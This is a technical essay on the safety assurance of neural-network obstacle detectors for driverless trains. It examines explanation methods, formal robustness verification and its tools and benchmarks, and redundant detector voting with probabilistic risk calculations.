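*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) presents SHAP, which divides the score among the features using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a joint result among players. Suppose the person score is 0 with neither a vest nor a body outline visible, 0.1 with only the vest, 0.2 with only the outline and 0.9 with both. The vest raises the score by 0.1 if it is added first and by 0.7 if it is added after the outline, so its SHAP value is the average, 0.4. The outline's value is 0.5, and the two values add up to 0.9.

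Lundberg and Lee prove that, among methods that add up contributions in this way, only Shapley values satisfy three reasonable conditions, one of which is that the contributions sum to the score. But the values can't safely be used to predict the score when a feature is missing. An engineer might subtract the vest's 0.4 and expect a worker without a vest to score 0.5, but the actual score is 0.2, because this network needs both features.

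With 50 patches there are about 10¹⁵ combinations, so SHAP programs use a sample and often assume that the features vary independently. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues warn that SHAP is likely to misrepresent a model whose features are correlated. Neighbouring patches of a photograph are nearly always correlated. Greying out a torso while leaving the head and legs produces an image unlike anything the train's camera will record, and the network's response to it may be a poor guide to its response to real people.

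### Concepts and prototypes

Engineers who suspect that the network is responding to the vest can test this with TCAV, a method from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017). They collect images of orange cloth and a set of random images. About 30 examples of a concept were enough in some of the paper's experiments. They then run both sets through the network and train a simple classifier to separate the values the two sets produce in one layer. The classifier gives a direction in that layer that represents "orange cloth". For each image of a person, the engineers calculate whether a small step in that direction would raise the person score. The TCAV score is the share of these images for which it would.

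Even a random set of pictures yields a direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random images, and discard concepts whose scores do not differ consistently from 0.5. The concepts they kept include red for fire engines and stripes for zebras. The score reflects only whether the effect is positive, so a detector that depends slightly on orange cloth and one that depends on it entirely could both score 1. The method can also test only concepts that the engineers have thought of.

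Mechanistic interpretability is a more ambitious approach, in which researchers try to work out what the units of a network compute and how they combine to produce an answer. As of late 2026, they can identify many meaningful features inside vision networks but cannot fully explain a large network. A supplier can use such findings to show that a detector contains a feature for human shapes, but not to rule out another feature suppressing the detection.

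Another approach builds comparison with examples into the network itself. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduces ProtoPNet, a network that stores prototypes, each corresponding to a small part of a training image. It converts a new image into a grid of internal values, measures how close each part of the grid is to each prototype, and adds up the weighted similarities for each class. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) gives the example of a bird that the network classifies as a clay-colored sparrow because its head and wing bars resemble those in the sparrow prototypes. Chen and colleagues report accuracy comparable to that of similar networks without prototypes.

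*Interpretable Railway Object Classification Using Part-Prototype Networks* (2026) uses ProtoPNet to classify obstacles and pedestrians in the OSDaR23 railway recordings. Adding carefully chosen altered copies of the training images improved precision and recall, and the prototypes appeared robust. But such a classifier only names an object in an image, and a train's perception system must also locate the object in a wide scene.

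Even with prototypes, ProtoPNet is still partly a black box, because an ordinary convolutional network produces the values it compares. If it matches a worker to a stored torso, the reason could be the shape or the colour of the vest. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) adds a method to explain the prototypes.

According to Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, the only safe way at present to get a trustworthy explanation is to use a model that is interpretable by design, such as linear regression or a decision tree. Railways have used readable models for interlocking, where the inputs are already meaningful. A readable decision tree that took two million pixels as inputs would be much harder to build.

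### The husky and the wolf

*Why Should I Trust You?* also contains the best-known demonstration of an explanation exposing a hidden fault. The experimenters deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier answered "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

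The researchers then showed ten of the classifier's answers to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. The classifier had labelled eight images correctly and misclassified a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students answered questions about the classifier, then answered them again after seeing the same images with LIME explanations.

| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
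|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier to work in the real world | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

A network can be right 80% of the time without using the animal at all, and an explanation can make this obvious to an assessor from a few images. Even a score of 100% on wolves in snow would have been no better evidence that the network was using the animal.

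The experiment was an easy case, though. Snow lies beside the animal, so highlighting the snow reveals the fault, whereas an orange vest lies on the person, so highlighting it would not show whether the network responds to the vest or the person. The students judged only a bad classifier, so the experiment cannot show whether explanations would also have made them distrust a good one. No group saw the images twice without explanations, and some students might have noticed the snow on a second look. The two wrong answers already pointed to the fault, and a test set with more wolves on grass would have exposed it without any explanation.

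### Whether the explanation matches the network

An explanation is faithful if the parts it highlights are the ones the network relies on. Early work often judged heat maps by eye, and Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* why this is unsafe. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the heat maps before and after. They also compared heat maps from a normally trained network with those from a network trained on shuffled labels.

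Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which produce sharper pictures, failed. Their maps barely changed even when the network had lost everything it had learned, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without training. For some other methods, the outline of a bird remained visible after the experimenters had randomised several blocks of layers, although the map's numerical values had changed.

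These results now need some qualification. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the randomisation test depends on the task, and that Guided Backpropagation passes a modified version. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended the tests from classifiers to detectors. Passing the test also proves little on its own, because a map can change when the weights change and still mark the wrong pixels.

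Later evaluations therefore remove the highlighted parts first and measure how quickly the score falls. The result depends on how the parts are removed. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compared seven kinds of heat map for a network that classifies breast scans. It removed parts of the scan either by painting them black or by attention masking, which leaves them out of the network's calculation. The table gives the area under the falling curve for two of the heat-map methods and for a random order of removal, with lower values being better.

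| Order of removal | Painted black | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.417 |

HiResCAM appears no better than chance when parts of the scan are painted black, but clearly better than chance when attention masking hides them instead. Black areas make the scan so unlike the training data that the score falls wherever they are placed. Attention masking avoids this but works only in transformers, the type of network used in that study.

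Florez-Zela (2026), in *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift*, checked explanations for a YOLOv8s pedestrian detector on 300 pedestrians from each of two sets of video from moving cars, PIE and JAAD. The main method, D-RISE, runs the detector on 2,000 randomly masked copies of the image. When the highlighted pixels were removed, explanations scored as most faithful for weak detections, but mostly as an artefact of weak detections having little score to lose. The measure's correlation with the strength of the detection was 0.70 on PIE and 0.82 on JAAD.

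Florez-Zela used the same detector on the PIE and JAAD datasets and compared only detections of similar strength. The explanations were still less faithful on PIE in the middle three of five strength bands. A supplier that shows its explanations are faithful on one railway line would therefore have to check them again on another.

The audit also left out the most dangerous cases. Florez-Zela began with 6,000 pedestrians from each dataset, and the detector failed to locate 1,614 of them in PIE and 1,253 in JAAD accurately enough to count as detected. D-RISE explains a detection, so it had nothing to explain for these pedestrians, who would be false negatives on a railway.

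Training a network differently may make explanations of it more faithful. *Smaller is Better* (2025) found that explanations of pruned traffic-sign classifiers, which had some of their connections removed, were consistently more faithful than explanations of normally trained ones. It concludes that post-hoc explanations are not a reliable way to understand the normally trained networks' answers.

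### Whether explanations help people predict mistakes

Even a faithful explanation is useful to an assessor only if it improves their judgement. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) tested this by showing people a classifier's answers to five images, with or without explanations, and asking them to predict its answers to seven new ones. People given uninformative explanations predicted less accurately than people given none. A misleading heat map in a safety case could therefore leave an assessor with worse judgement than if there were no heat map.

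Results are better when people can check the explanation. In *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (2026), a network answers questions about documents and marks the evidence it used. Participants could reliably tell right answers from wrong ones, and said they would double-check an answer even when the evidence looked strong. An operator can check a detector's "person" label in the same way, by looking at the marked region, but "no obstacle" describes the whole scene, so there is no single region to check.

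An explanation that people find helpful may not be faithful. Selvaraju and colleagues reported that Guided Grad-CAM helped untrained people pick the stronger of two networks, but it was among the methods that failed the tests of Adebayo and colleagues.

### What a railway could use explanations for

The best-supported use of explanations is finding defects during development. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues report that railway engineers already use them this way on networks that recognise wayside signals or classify wheel damage. The explanations need not be very reliable, because engineers can test what they suggest. If a heat map suggests that a detector depends on vests, engineers can photograph the same workers without vests and count how many the detector misses. The safety evidence then comes from this test, which takes only an afternoon on the test track if the suggestion turns out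 to be wrong.

Explanations offer much less for traceability, which means linking each requirement to the software that fulfils it. A heat map only links one answer to one region of one image. Concept scores come a little closer, because a supplier could write a requirement that detection must not depend on orange clothing and attach the TCAV result and the matching tests. Most of the network's parameters would still have no requirement. European aviation guidance sets separate objectives for explainability, but a railway supplier would still need traceability at SIL 3 and SIL 4.

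Operators have little time to study an explanation. Boucault and colleagues want them to have the skills and tools to question a network's output, but distinguish a quick judgement by one person from an investigation by several specialists. At 160 km/h, a train travels 222 metres while a remote operator studies a heat map for five seconds. If the detector takes 10 milliseconds per image, D-RISE would need 20 seconds to process 2,000 masked copies, during which the train would travel almost 900 metres. Heat maps are more practical for reviewing cracks in rails, where a maintenance team can take an hour. Even there, as Boucault and colleagues point out, the team has nothing to question if the network fails to report a crack.

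Investigators have plenty of time after an accident to examine what the network did. Boucault and colleagues require that investigators be able to reproduce its behaviour, which means keeping the network in the same state and recording its input. They also ask whether suppliers should freeze learning before service and which data a secure recorder should store. With both the network and the images, investigators can draw a heat map, and they can also change the colour of the victim's coat or brighten the scene and run the network again. If the network finds the person only in the brighter version, investigators have direct evidence that the light mattered.

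### The SAFEXPLAIN railway case

The EU-funded project SAFEXPLAIN began in October 2022 and aimed to reconcile deep learning with functional safety in cars, spacecraft and trains. The research centre IKERLAN led the railway case. SAFEXPLAIN's *Moving from automated trains to autonomous trains* (2023) describes a vision system that has to detect people and obstacles on the line ahead and at the train's doors, and estimate their positions. IKERLAN simulated the algorithms' inputs and outputs to avoid buying expensive equipment. The project team hoped that explanations would help convince certification authorities that the AI-based sensors had been trained properly, and would also help diagnose problems in service.

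Much of the work concerned whether to trust a network's answer rather than why the network gave it. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, on the European Commission's research website, covers the project up to March 2024 and describes three checks: one for input unlike the training data (such as a dog, for a network trained only on people), one for familiar input on which the network is still unreliable, and one for images with too little information, such as those with overlapping objects. The partners had also moved the case studies onto NVIDIA's Orin computing platform.

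The project reported meeting almost all its requirements for that period. But the report gives no miss rate or false-alarm rate for the railway detector, and doesn't measure whether its explanations were faithful. In July 2025, insideHPC's *BSC’s SAFEXPLAIN Project* (2025) announced complete demonstrators for September, including one for rail, and that month SAFEXPLAIN (2025) published a catalogue of scenarios with a railway part. Another supplier could reuse the development process and the scenarios, but would have to measure detection performance for itself.

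### Does safety need an explanation?

Engineers disagree about whether anyone should have to explain a detector. Supporters argue that safety work depends on knowing causes. When Schäfer and Cichon's simulated locomotive braked for cubes on the neighbouring track, the cause was a map with too few points. Engineers could add points and work out which curves the change would affect. If a network misses a person and nobody knows why, engineers can retrain it, but they cannot say where else the same fault occurs. SAFEXPLAIN (2023) calls deep learning inherently at odds with functional safety requirements because it lacks transparency and explainability.

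The opposing view is that demonstrated behaviour and sound system design are enough. Railways already rely on drivers, whose perception nobody can inspect. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) notes that detailed regulations and a three-year safety cycle govern the safety-critical tasks of human operators. The train's design can also limit the damage a network can do. *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024) adds a small deterministic monitor to a YOLO-based train perception system and runs many randomised simulations to estimate how likely dangerous errors are, without explaining what the network responds to.

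The comparison with drivers has a weakness, because drivers make different mistakes from one another, while all trains with the same network repeat the same mistake. Testing also cannot confirm the strictest failure rates before service, so an assessor has good reason to want further evidence. Post-hoc explanations do not yet provide it, because they can misrepresent how the network reached its output and are least informative about the people a detector fails to find.

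An experiment could settle part of the dispute by testing whether explanations help assessors predict a detector's mistakes. One group would see only the detector's test results, and another would also see explanations. Both would then predict which new railway scenes the detector will get wrong. *Sparks of Explainability* and *VisionLogic* (2025) have already used similar designs, with control groups, for image classifiers. If the second group predicted more of the cases where the detector missed a person, without also predicting misses that didn't happen, a supplier could justify giving explanations some weight in a safety case.

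## Proving limits on what a network can do

Tests and heat maps deal with one image at a time. A detector that finds a track worker in 10,000 images may still miss the worker in an image that differs from one of them by a few shades of grey. A mathematical proof can cover every image within a stated range, including images nobody has taken. It is hard to find a range small enough for a proof to be feasible but large enough to matter on a railway.

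### How small changes flip an answer

A network sums many weighted inputs, so tiny changes to all of them can add up to a large change in its score. Suppose a simple classifier takes a million pixel values between 0 and 1, and each weight is either 0.001 or −0.001. An ordinary camera divides the range from black to white into 255 steps. If random noise moves every pixel up or down by one step, the effects mostly cancel and the score typically changes by about 0.004. If someone instead raises every pixel with a positive weight by one step and lowers all the others, the score rises by 3.9, though the image would look the same to a person.

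Engineers call an image altered on purpose in this way an adversarial input. Programs search for such inputs by following the gradient in small steps while keeping each pixel within an allowed range. If the search finds none, one may still exist. Rain and camera noise are not designed to exploit a network's weak points, so they are much less likely to produce an adversarial input. But because adversarial inputs exist, a correct answer for one image does not guarantee a correct answer for an almost identical one.

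A network is locally robust at an image x if it gives the same answer for every image x′ that satisfies:

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The bars stand for the size of the change, and ε is the largest size allowed. Most work measures size by the largest change to any single pixel value, so ε = 2/255 lets every pixel vary independently by up to two steps up or down. Even a grey image of only 100 pixels then has 5¹⁰⁰ (about 10⁷⁰) variants, too many to test.

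Verification tools work with ranges of values. In *From Decoupled to Coupled*, Luo and Liu (2026) give two properties for judging such a tool. It is sound if it confirms only true claims, and complete if it confirms every true claim.

### A proof by hand

The toy network that compares a patch of track with the ballast around it is small enough to verify by hand. Its two ReLU units measure how much lighter and how much darker the patch is than the ballast, and it reports an obstacle if the sum of their outputs exceeds 0.2.

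For clear, dry track with a patch brightness of 0.45 and a ballast brightness of 0.40, the score is 0.05. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the network still reports "clear" if each brightness changes by up to 0.06. The simplest method, interval propagation, carries the lowest and highest possible values through the network.

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.39 | 0.51 |
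| Ballast | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Patch minus ballast | −0.07 | 0.17 |
| Unit 1 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Ballast minus patch | −0.17 | 0.07 |
| Unit 2 | 0 | 0.07 |
| Score | 0 | 0.24 |

Interval propagation gives a highest score of 0.24, which is above 0.2, so the proof fails. However, no image in the range can score that high. Unit 1 reaches 0.17 only when the patch is lighter than the ballast, and unit 2 reaches 0.07 only when it is darker, so the two units cannot reach their maximums together, as interval propagation assumes. The true maximum is 0.17. For this image, interval propagation can prove robustness only up to ε = 0.05, although the network is robust up to 0.075. In a deep network, this looseness can grow from layer to layer until the bounds are useless.

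Linear bound propagation keeps a formula for each unit instead of two numbers. Let z be patch minus ballast, which lies between −0.07 and 0.17. A straight line drawn above each unit's output over that range gives:

unit 1 ≤ 0.17(z + 0.07) / 0.24

unit 2 ≤ 0.07(0.17 − z) / 0.24

The sum of the two is at most (0.10z + 0.0238) / 0.24, which never exceeds 0.17, so the proof now succeeds. The bound happens to be exact here, but in larger networks the straight lines usually leave a gap between the bound and the true maximum.

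### Exact solvers and branch and bound

An engineer can also close the gap by treating the two cases separately. If the patch is at least as light as the ballast, unit 2 outputs zero and the score is at most 0.17. If the patch is darker, unit 1 outputs zero and the score is at most 0.07. Splitting the problem into cases always works in principle, but each extra unit can double the number of cases.

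Exact solvers are designed to avoid examining every combination. Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues introduced in 2017, is a satisfiability solver, a program that searches for values that meet a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. Here the conditions describe the network's arithmetic, the permitted changes to the image and a wrong answer. An image that meets them all is a counterexample, and if none exists, the network is robust within that range.

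Mixed-integer solvers handle the same problem with a variable a for each unit, which can be only 0 or 1. For a unit whose total z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the output y must satisfy:

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u·a,  y ≤ z − l(1 − a)

Setting a to 1 forces y to equal z, and setting it to 0 forces y to be zero. A general optimisation program can then search for a wrong answer.

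In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) explain that complete methods are limited to small networks, while incomplete ones can handle large vision networks but may not reach a conclusion. Branch and bound combines the two. The program first calculates quick bounds. If they are too loose, it splits a unit into its "on" and "off" cases, calculates tighter bounds for each, and continues only with the unsettled cases.

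The leading tool of this kind is α,β-CROWN. It tightens the bounds by adjusting its α values, which are the slopes of the lines that bound the units' outputs from below. Its β values add the conditions from each split to the calculation. It processes many cases at once on graphics processors and stops when it finds a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing requires no analysis of the network's units. Engineers make many copies of an image, add random noise to each, run the network on all of them and take the majority answer. The guarantee applies to this majority answer, not to a single run of the network.

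Suppose the noise in each pixel follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the network outputs "obstacle" for a share p of all possible noisy copies, where p is more than one half. If the original image changes by a distance r, the whole cloud of noisy copies shifts by r/σ standard deviations. In the worst case, the share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. "Obstacle" keeps its majority as long as:

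r < σΦ⁻¹(p)

This limit is the certified radius, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is about 0.58. If the change is spread evenly over the 6.2 million values of a 1,920 × 1,080 colour image, the radius allows each value to change by only 0.06 brightness steps. If only a patch of 10 × 10 pixels changes, each value in the patch can change by almost nine steps.

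The guarantee is statistical because engineers have to estimate p from a sample. If the network outputs "obstacle" for all of 1,000 noisy copies, they can say with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 0.62. With 10,000 copies, the radius rises only to 0.80. Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so it is closer to a test result than a proof.

The train would also have to run the vote while in service. Processing 1,000 copies one after another at 10 milliseconds each would take 10 seconds, during which a train at 160 km/h would travel 444 metres. Noise with σ = 0.25 amounts to 64 brightness steps and would probably hide a distant person only two pixels wide.

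*LipSSD* (2026), a paper on making object detectors more robust, describes a variant called Median Smoothing that covers both box positions and object classes. This suits detectors better than treating them as classifiers, but the guarantee still applies only within the same kind of radius.

### What tools could prove in 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest comparison of verification tools, with thirteen run on cloud computers of equal cost. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table gives its results on four image benchmarks.

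| Network | Image size in pixels | Permitted change | Result | Time per solved case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small YOLO object detector | 52 × 52 | Bounded pixel changes | 66 of 72 proved | Mostly about 2 seconds |
| VGG16 classifier, 138 million parameters | 224 × 224 | From one pixel to all of them | 18 of 18 proved | 9 seconds to 18 minutes |
| TinyImageNet classifier, 3.6 million parameters | 56 × 56 | Small pixel changes | 139 proved and 38 refuted of 200 | Up to 100 seconds |
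| Traffic-sign classifiers, 0.9–1.8 million parameters | 30 × 30 to 64 × 64 | 1 to 15 brightness steps | None proved and 36 refuted of 45 | Mostly under 6 seconds |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The tool finished every VGG16 case but could not prove any for traffic-sign networks about a hundredth of the size. Difficulty also depends on how the engineers trained the network and what they are trying to prove.

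The YOLO result is the closest to train perception, but a 1,920 × 1,080 image has 767 times as many pixels as the benchmark's images. The benchmark's designers replaced most of the original YOLOv2 network with a much smaller one and trained it to resist adversarial inputs. They count a case as proved if at least one box still predicts the same object with enough confidence, but a train's perception system also needs the box to be in the right place. *LipSSD* cites work that bounds how far a predicted box can drift from the true one, but only for detectors that find a single object. *LipSSD* concludes that formal verification does not yet work for large detection models and datasets.

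Engineers can train a network so that proofs about it are easier, but it then makes more mistakes on ordinary images. Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks trained this way, using 10,000 test images for each network and allowing the verifier α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds per image.

| Images and ε | Correct on the original image | Correct and proved robust | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
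| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

CIFAR-10 consists of 32 × 32 pixel photographs in ten classes. When the engineers trained the network for a range of eight brightness steps instead of two, accuracy on unaltered photographs fell by 26 percentage points. A railway supplier with a 1% limit on missed obstacles could not accept a loss close to that size, even with a proof.

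### Brightness, blur and camera position

Letting every pixel vary independently is a poor model of most physical changes. When a cloud covers the sun, neighbouring pixels darken together. An engineer can describe a uniform change in brightness with a single number for the whole image. In the toy network, adding the same amount to patch and ballast cancels out, so the score stays at 0.05 however large the change. The proof for independent changes to the same two inputs worked only up to 0.075. Describing a physical change precisely can therefore make a proof easier and more useful.

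Luo and Liu describe the permitted images as all mixtures of an original and several altered copies. Their networks locate fixed points on an object, such as an aircraft parked at an airport. A mixed-integer solver considers all the points together and searches for a mixture that would move them too far. If it finds none, the network is robust for that set, but if it finds one, the result is inconclusive, because the calculation also includes outputs that the network may never produce. Luo and Liu report proving robustness in a high proportion of cases even with strict limits on error, where methods that check each point separately fail.

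An engineer could apply this to blur by including a blurred copy of the image. The proof would then cover any mixture of the sharp and blurred versions. But a half-and-half mixture is not quite the same as moderate blur, so the engineer would need several copies with different amounts of blur.

Camera movement is harder because it shifts edges across pixels, which can turn a pixel from black to white and back. Durand and colleagues calculate how each pixel's value changes as the camera moves, enclose the resulting curve between straight lines and pass those lines to a complete verification tool. The table shows their results beside a benchmark from the competition.

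| Task | Camera movement | Proved robust |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising indoor objects | As little as 0.01 mm or 0.00025° | 93% |
| Reading handwritten digits | Up to 1° sideways rotation | 76% |
| Reading handwritten digits | Up to 5° sideways rotation | 25% |
| Recognising traffic signs | Up to 5° or 1 m | 0% |
| Deciding whether a runway is visible | 10 cm | 16% |
| Deciding whether a runway is visible | 1° | 1% |

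The 93% was for a movement of a hundredth of a millimetre, which is far less than the vibration of a moving train. A rotation of one degree would shift the image from a train camera with a 30-degree field of view by about 64 pixels, and almost none of the runway images passed at that size. Nobody had trained the runway network for robustness, so these results do not show how well a network trained for camera movement would do. Verifying the traffic-sign networks took 89 minutes on average, and 178 checks ran out of time.

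The method for camera shifts assumes that the scene is flat, as road markings and runways nearly are. A person standing on the track breaks this assumption, because they appear to move against the background as the camera shifts. Rotating the camera about its own centre does not cause this problem, so a supplier could use the method to check what happens if someone knocks a camera slightly out of line. Durand and colleagues say that snow and lens flare fall well outside the small pixel changes that most tools handle.

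*LARD 2.0* (2026) notes that other aviation researchers have verified networks that estimate an aircraft's position from points on the runway. For railways, *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* notes that verification is hard to scale to large networks, and relies on its monitor instead.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

Verification works much better when the inputs have a clear meaning. For example, ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers trained 45 small networks to replace its large lookup table, and these became a standard test for verification tools. Each network has 300 units and takes five numbers describing a pair of aircraft, such as their speeds and the distance between them. It scores five possible instructions, and the one with the lowest score is selected.

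The lookup table specifies what the network should output, and engineers have also written ten safety properties in terms of flight situations. Under one of them, the network must not advise "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. This property covers a range of distances, angles and speeds. An assessor can judge whether it is right by reading it, and nobody has to choose test images.

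Verifying these properties originally took seconds to days per case, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 cases within the limit of 116 seconds. One of them, the French tool PyRAT, took between 1.1 and 2.8 seconds for each of the first 45. The three tools proved the property in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47, so solving a case does not necessarily mean that the network is safe.

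Even a complete set of proofs about single outputs would not show what happens as the aircraft follow the advice and the inputs change. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe* (2022) examined this feedback loop and found the compressed system unsafe.

*Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024) explains that control networks like these are relatively easy to verify because they usually have only a few simple layers. For a camera network, the lack of a specification is an even greater problem than size, because nobody can write a rule in terms of pixels for "a person lying between the rails at 300 metres". For the toy network, an engineer can require "obstacle" whenever the patch and the ballast differ by at least 0.25. The faulty version, which ignores dark objects, would fail this check, and the tool would output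 a dark patch as the counterexample even if nobody had ever photographed a dark coat.

Researchers sometimes get around this by connecting an image-generating network to the front of the network they want to verify. In one competition benchmark, the first network generates a picture from the distance to a car and four numbers that control the surroundings, and the second uses the picture to estimate the distance. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved 8 of the 21 cases and refuted 12. In a similar benchmark for a taxiing aircraft, it proved 59 of 60. This approach makes the specification readable, but the proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce, so it doesn't apply to a snow-covered car if the generator never produces one.

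### What a proof is worth to an assessor

Local robustness means that the answer stays the same, but that answer can be wrong. In the dark-coat image given to the faulty toy network, the patch has a brightness of 0.10 and the ballast 0.40. If each value can change by up to 0.1, the patch remains darker than the ballast. Unit 1 therefore outputs zero and the network ignores unit 2, so the score is always zero. This proves that the network reports "clear" and misses the person throughout the range. An assessor should count a robustness proof as evidence of correct detection only if the original label is right.

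A larger ε would not solve the problem of fog or dirt. On clear track, the patch might have the same brightness as the ballast, 0.40. An image with a patch brightness of 0.25 is then within 0.15 of both the clear track and the person in the dark coat. No network can be robust at both images with ε = 0.15, because it would have to give two different answers for the image in between. Low-contrast objects need an even smaller ε. Fog can easily change pixels by more than that, and an unfamiliar object such as a sofa may not resemble any of the chosen images.

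Proofs also do little to reduce the number of test encounters a supplier needs. Proving local robustness around each of 10,000 images still depends on somebody's selection of those images, and it does not show how often other scenes occur. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), assurance of a network in practice often consists of testing it on images kept out of training. EN 50716 accepts formal proof as evidence, but a proof of local robustness covers only a small part of what a detector has to do.

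A supplier can still use a verification tool for a narrow requirement, such as resistance to camera noise. Engineers can measure the noise, set the perturbation bound ε to cover it and run the tool on every image of a person lying on the track in twilight. The supplier should report how many cases the tool proved, refuted and left unfinished. The counterexamples are useful during development. The unfinished cases are not evidence of robustness, and an assessor would want to know if most of them involved distant people.

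The assessor also has to trust the tool. In the competition's main track, NeuralSAT gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and even α,β-CROWN gave one. On a set of image networks, another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 cases in just over a second each, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT may be better at this task, but the benchmark would be unlikely to expose a tool that wrongly reported a proof, because its designers had removed nearly all cases with known counterexamples. ACT also gave ten wrong or unsupported answers on other benchmarks.

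Rounding is another reason a proof may not hold on the train. Many tools use exact arithmetic in their proofs, whereas the train's computer rounds each result. Ladner and colleagues specified a single software version for checking counterexamples, because the order of the arithmetic can change the result in borderline cases. A supplier therefore needs a margin around the decision threshold, or a tool that accounts for the rounding on its own hardware. The supplier also has to repeat the proof if it retrains the network.

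*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a verification program that has itself been proved correct. Its developers found errors in both the design and the code of earlier programs. Alternatively, a tool can output each proof in a form that a separate, simpler program can check, so that the assessor has to trust only the checker. This matters more because tools change quickly. The runner-up in the 2026 competition, Vibecheck, was largely the work of an AI coding assistant over two months. The competition's organisers eventually want to require tools to produce checkable proofs.

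## Combining detectors and monitoring them in service

Neither testing nor proof gives a supplier a detector that never misses anyone, but a train can carry several. If two detectors each miss 1% of people and their mistakes are independent, both miss the same person only once in 10,000 encounters. Showing that a single detector misses people this rarely would take about 30,000 staged encounters without a miss.

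### Voting

A voter is a simple component that turns several detectors' outputs into one decision. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) describes three common rules, which accept a detection if any detector reports it, if at least half do, or only if all do. The table applies these rules to three detectors with independent errors, each of which misses 1 obstacle in 100 and raises a false alarm once every 100 km.

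| The train brakes if | Missed obstacles | False stops |
|---|---|---|
| Its only detector reports an obstacle | 1 in 100 | One every 100 km |
| Any of three detectors does | 1 in 1,000,000 | One every 34 km |
| At least two of three do | 1 in 3,400 | One every 3,400 km |
| All three do | 1 in 34 | One every 1,000,000 km |

A majority vote reduces both misses and false stops, but braking on any report gives by far the fewest misses, with three times as many false stops as a single detector. Railways usually call this second design "three-out-of-three", which can be confusing because the name describes agreement that the track is clear. As Peleska and colleagues define the term, the voter accepts a result only if all three channels agree and otherwise puts the train in a safe state, so one report of an obstacle is enough to stop the train.

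### Three modules with two channels each

In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska calculate how safe such a design could make driverless freight trains that run at up to 120 km/h and use cameras alone.

The detector has three modules, each with two channels that have separate cameras, processor boards, power supplies and wiring. One channel uses a neural network and the other preferably uses conventional image processing. Each module's voter reports an obstacle if either channel does, and uses the shorter distance if both do. It also reports a fault if the channels disagree for long. A second voter compares the three modules and brakes the train as soon as they no longer agree.

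The calculation uses a Markov model, a set of states and the rates at which the system moves between them. Each state records what is in front of the cameras, how far each channel has processed the image and what it has passed on. If an obstacle is present, the network channel moves to "obstacle" with probability 1 − p and to "no obstacle" with probability p. A stochastic model checker, a program that calculates how likely a model is to reach a given state, then adds up the probabilities of all routes that end in an undetected error. Gleirscher and colleagues left the miss probabilities of the two channels as symbols, so the result is a formula that a supplier can later fill in with measured values.

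They then assumed that each channel misses 4% of obstacles:

one module misses: 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016

all three modules miss: 0.0016³ = 4.1 × 10⁻⁹

hazards per hour: (2 / 24) × 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ = 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰

The result is almost 300 times lower than the paper's limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour, which comes from SIL 3. Faults in the cameras and voters hardly affect it. A single module would fail about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ times per hour. The paper gives 6 × 10⁻⁵, which does not follow from its inputs. The low result therefore comes almost entirely from multiplying the modules' miss probabilities together.

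| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Miss probability of each channel | 4% | Assumed; published reports suggested that neither kind of channel would get below 2% |
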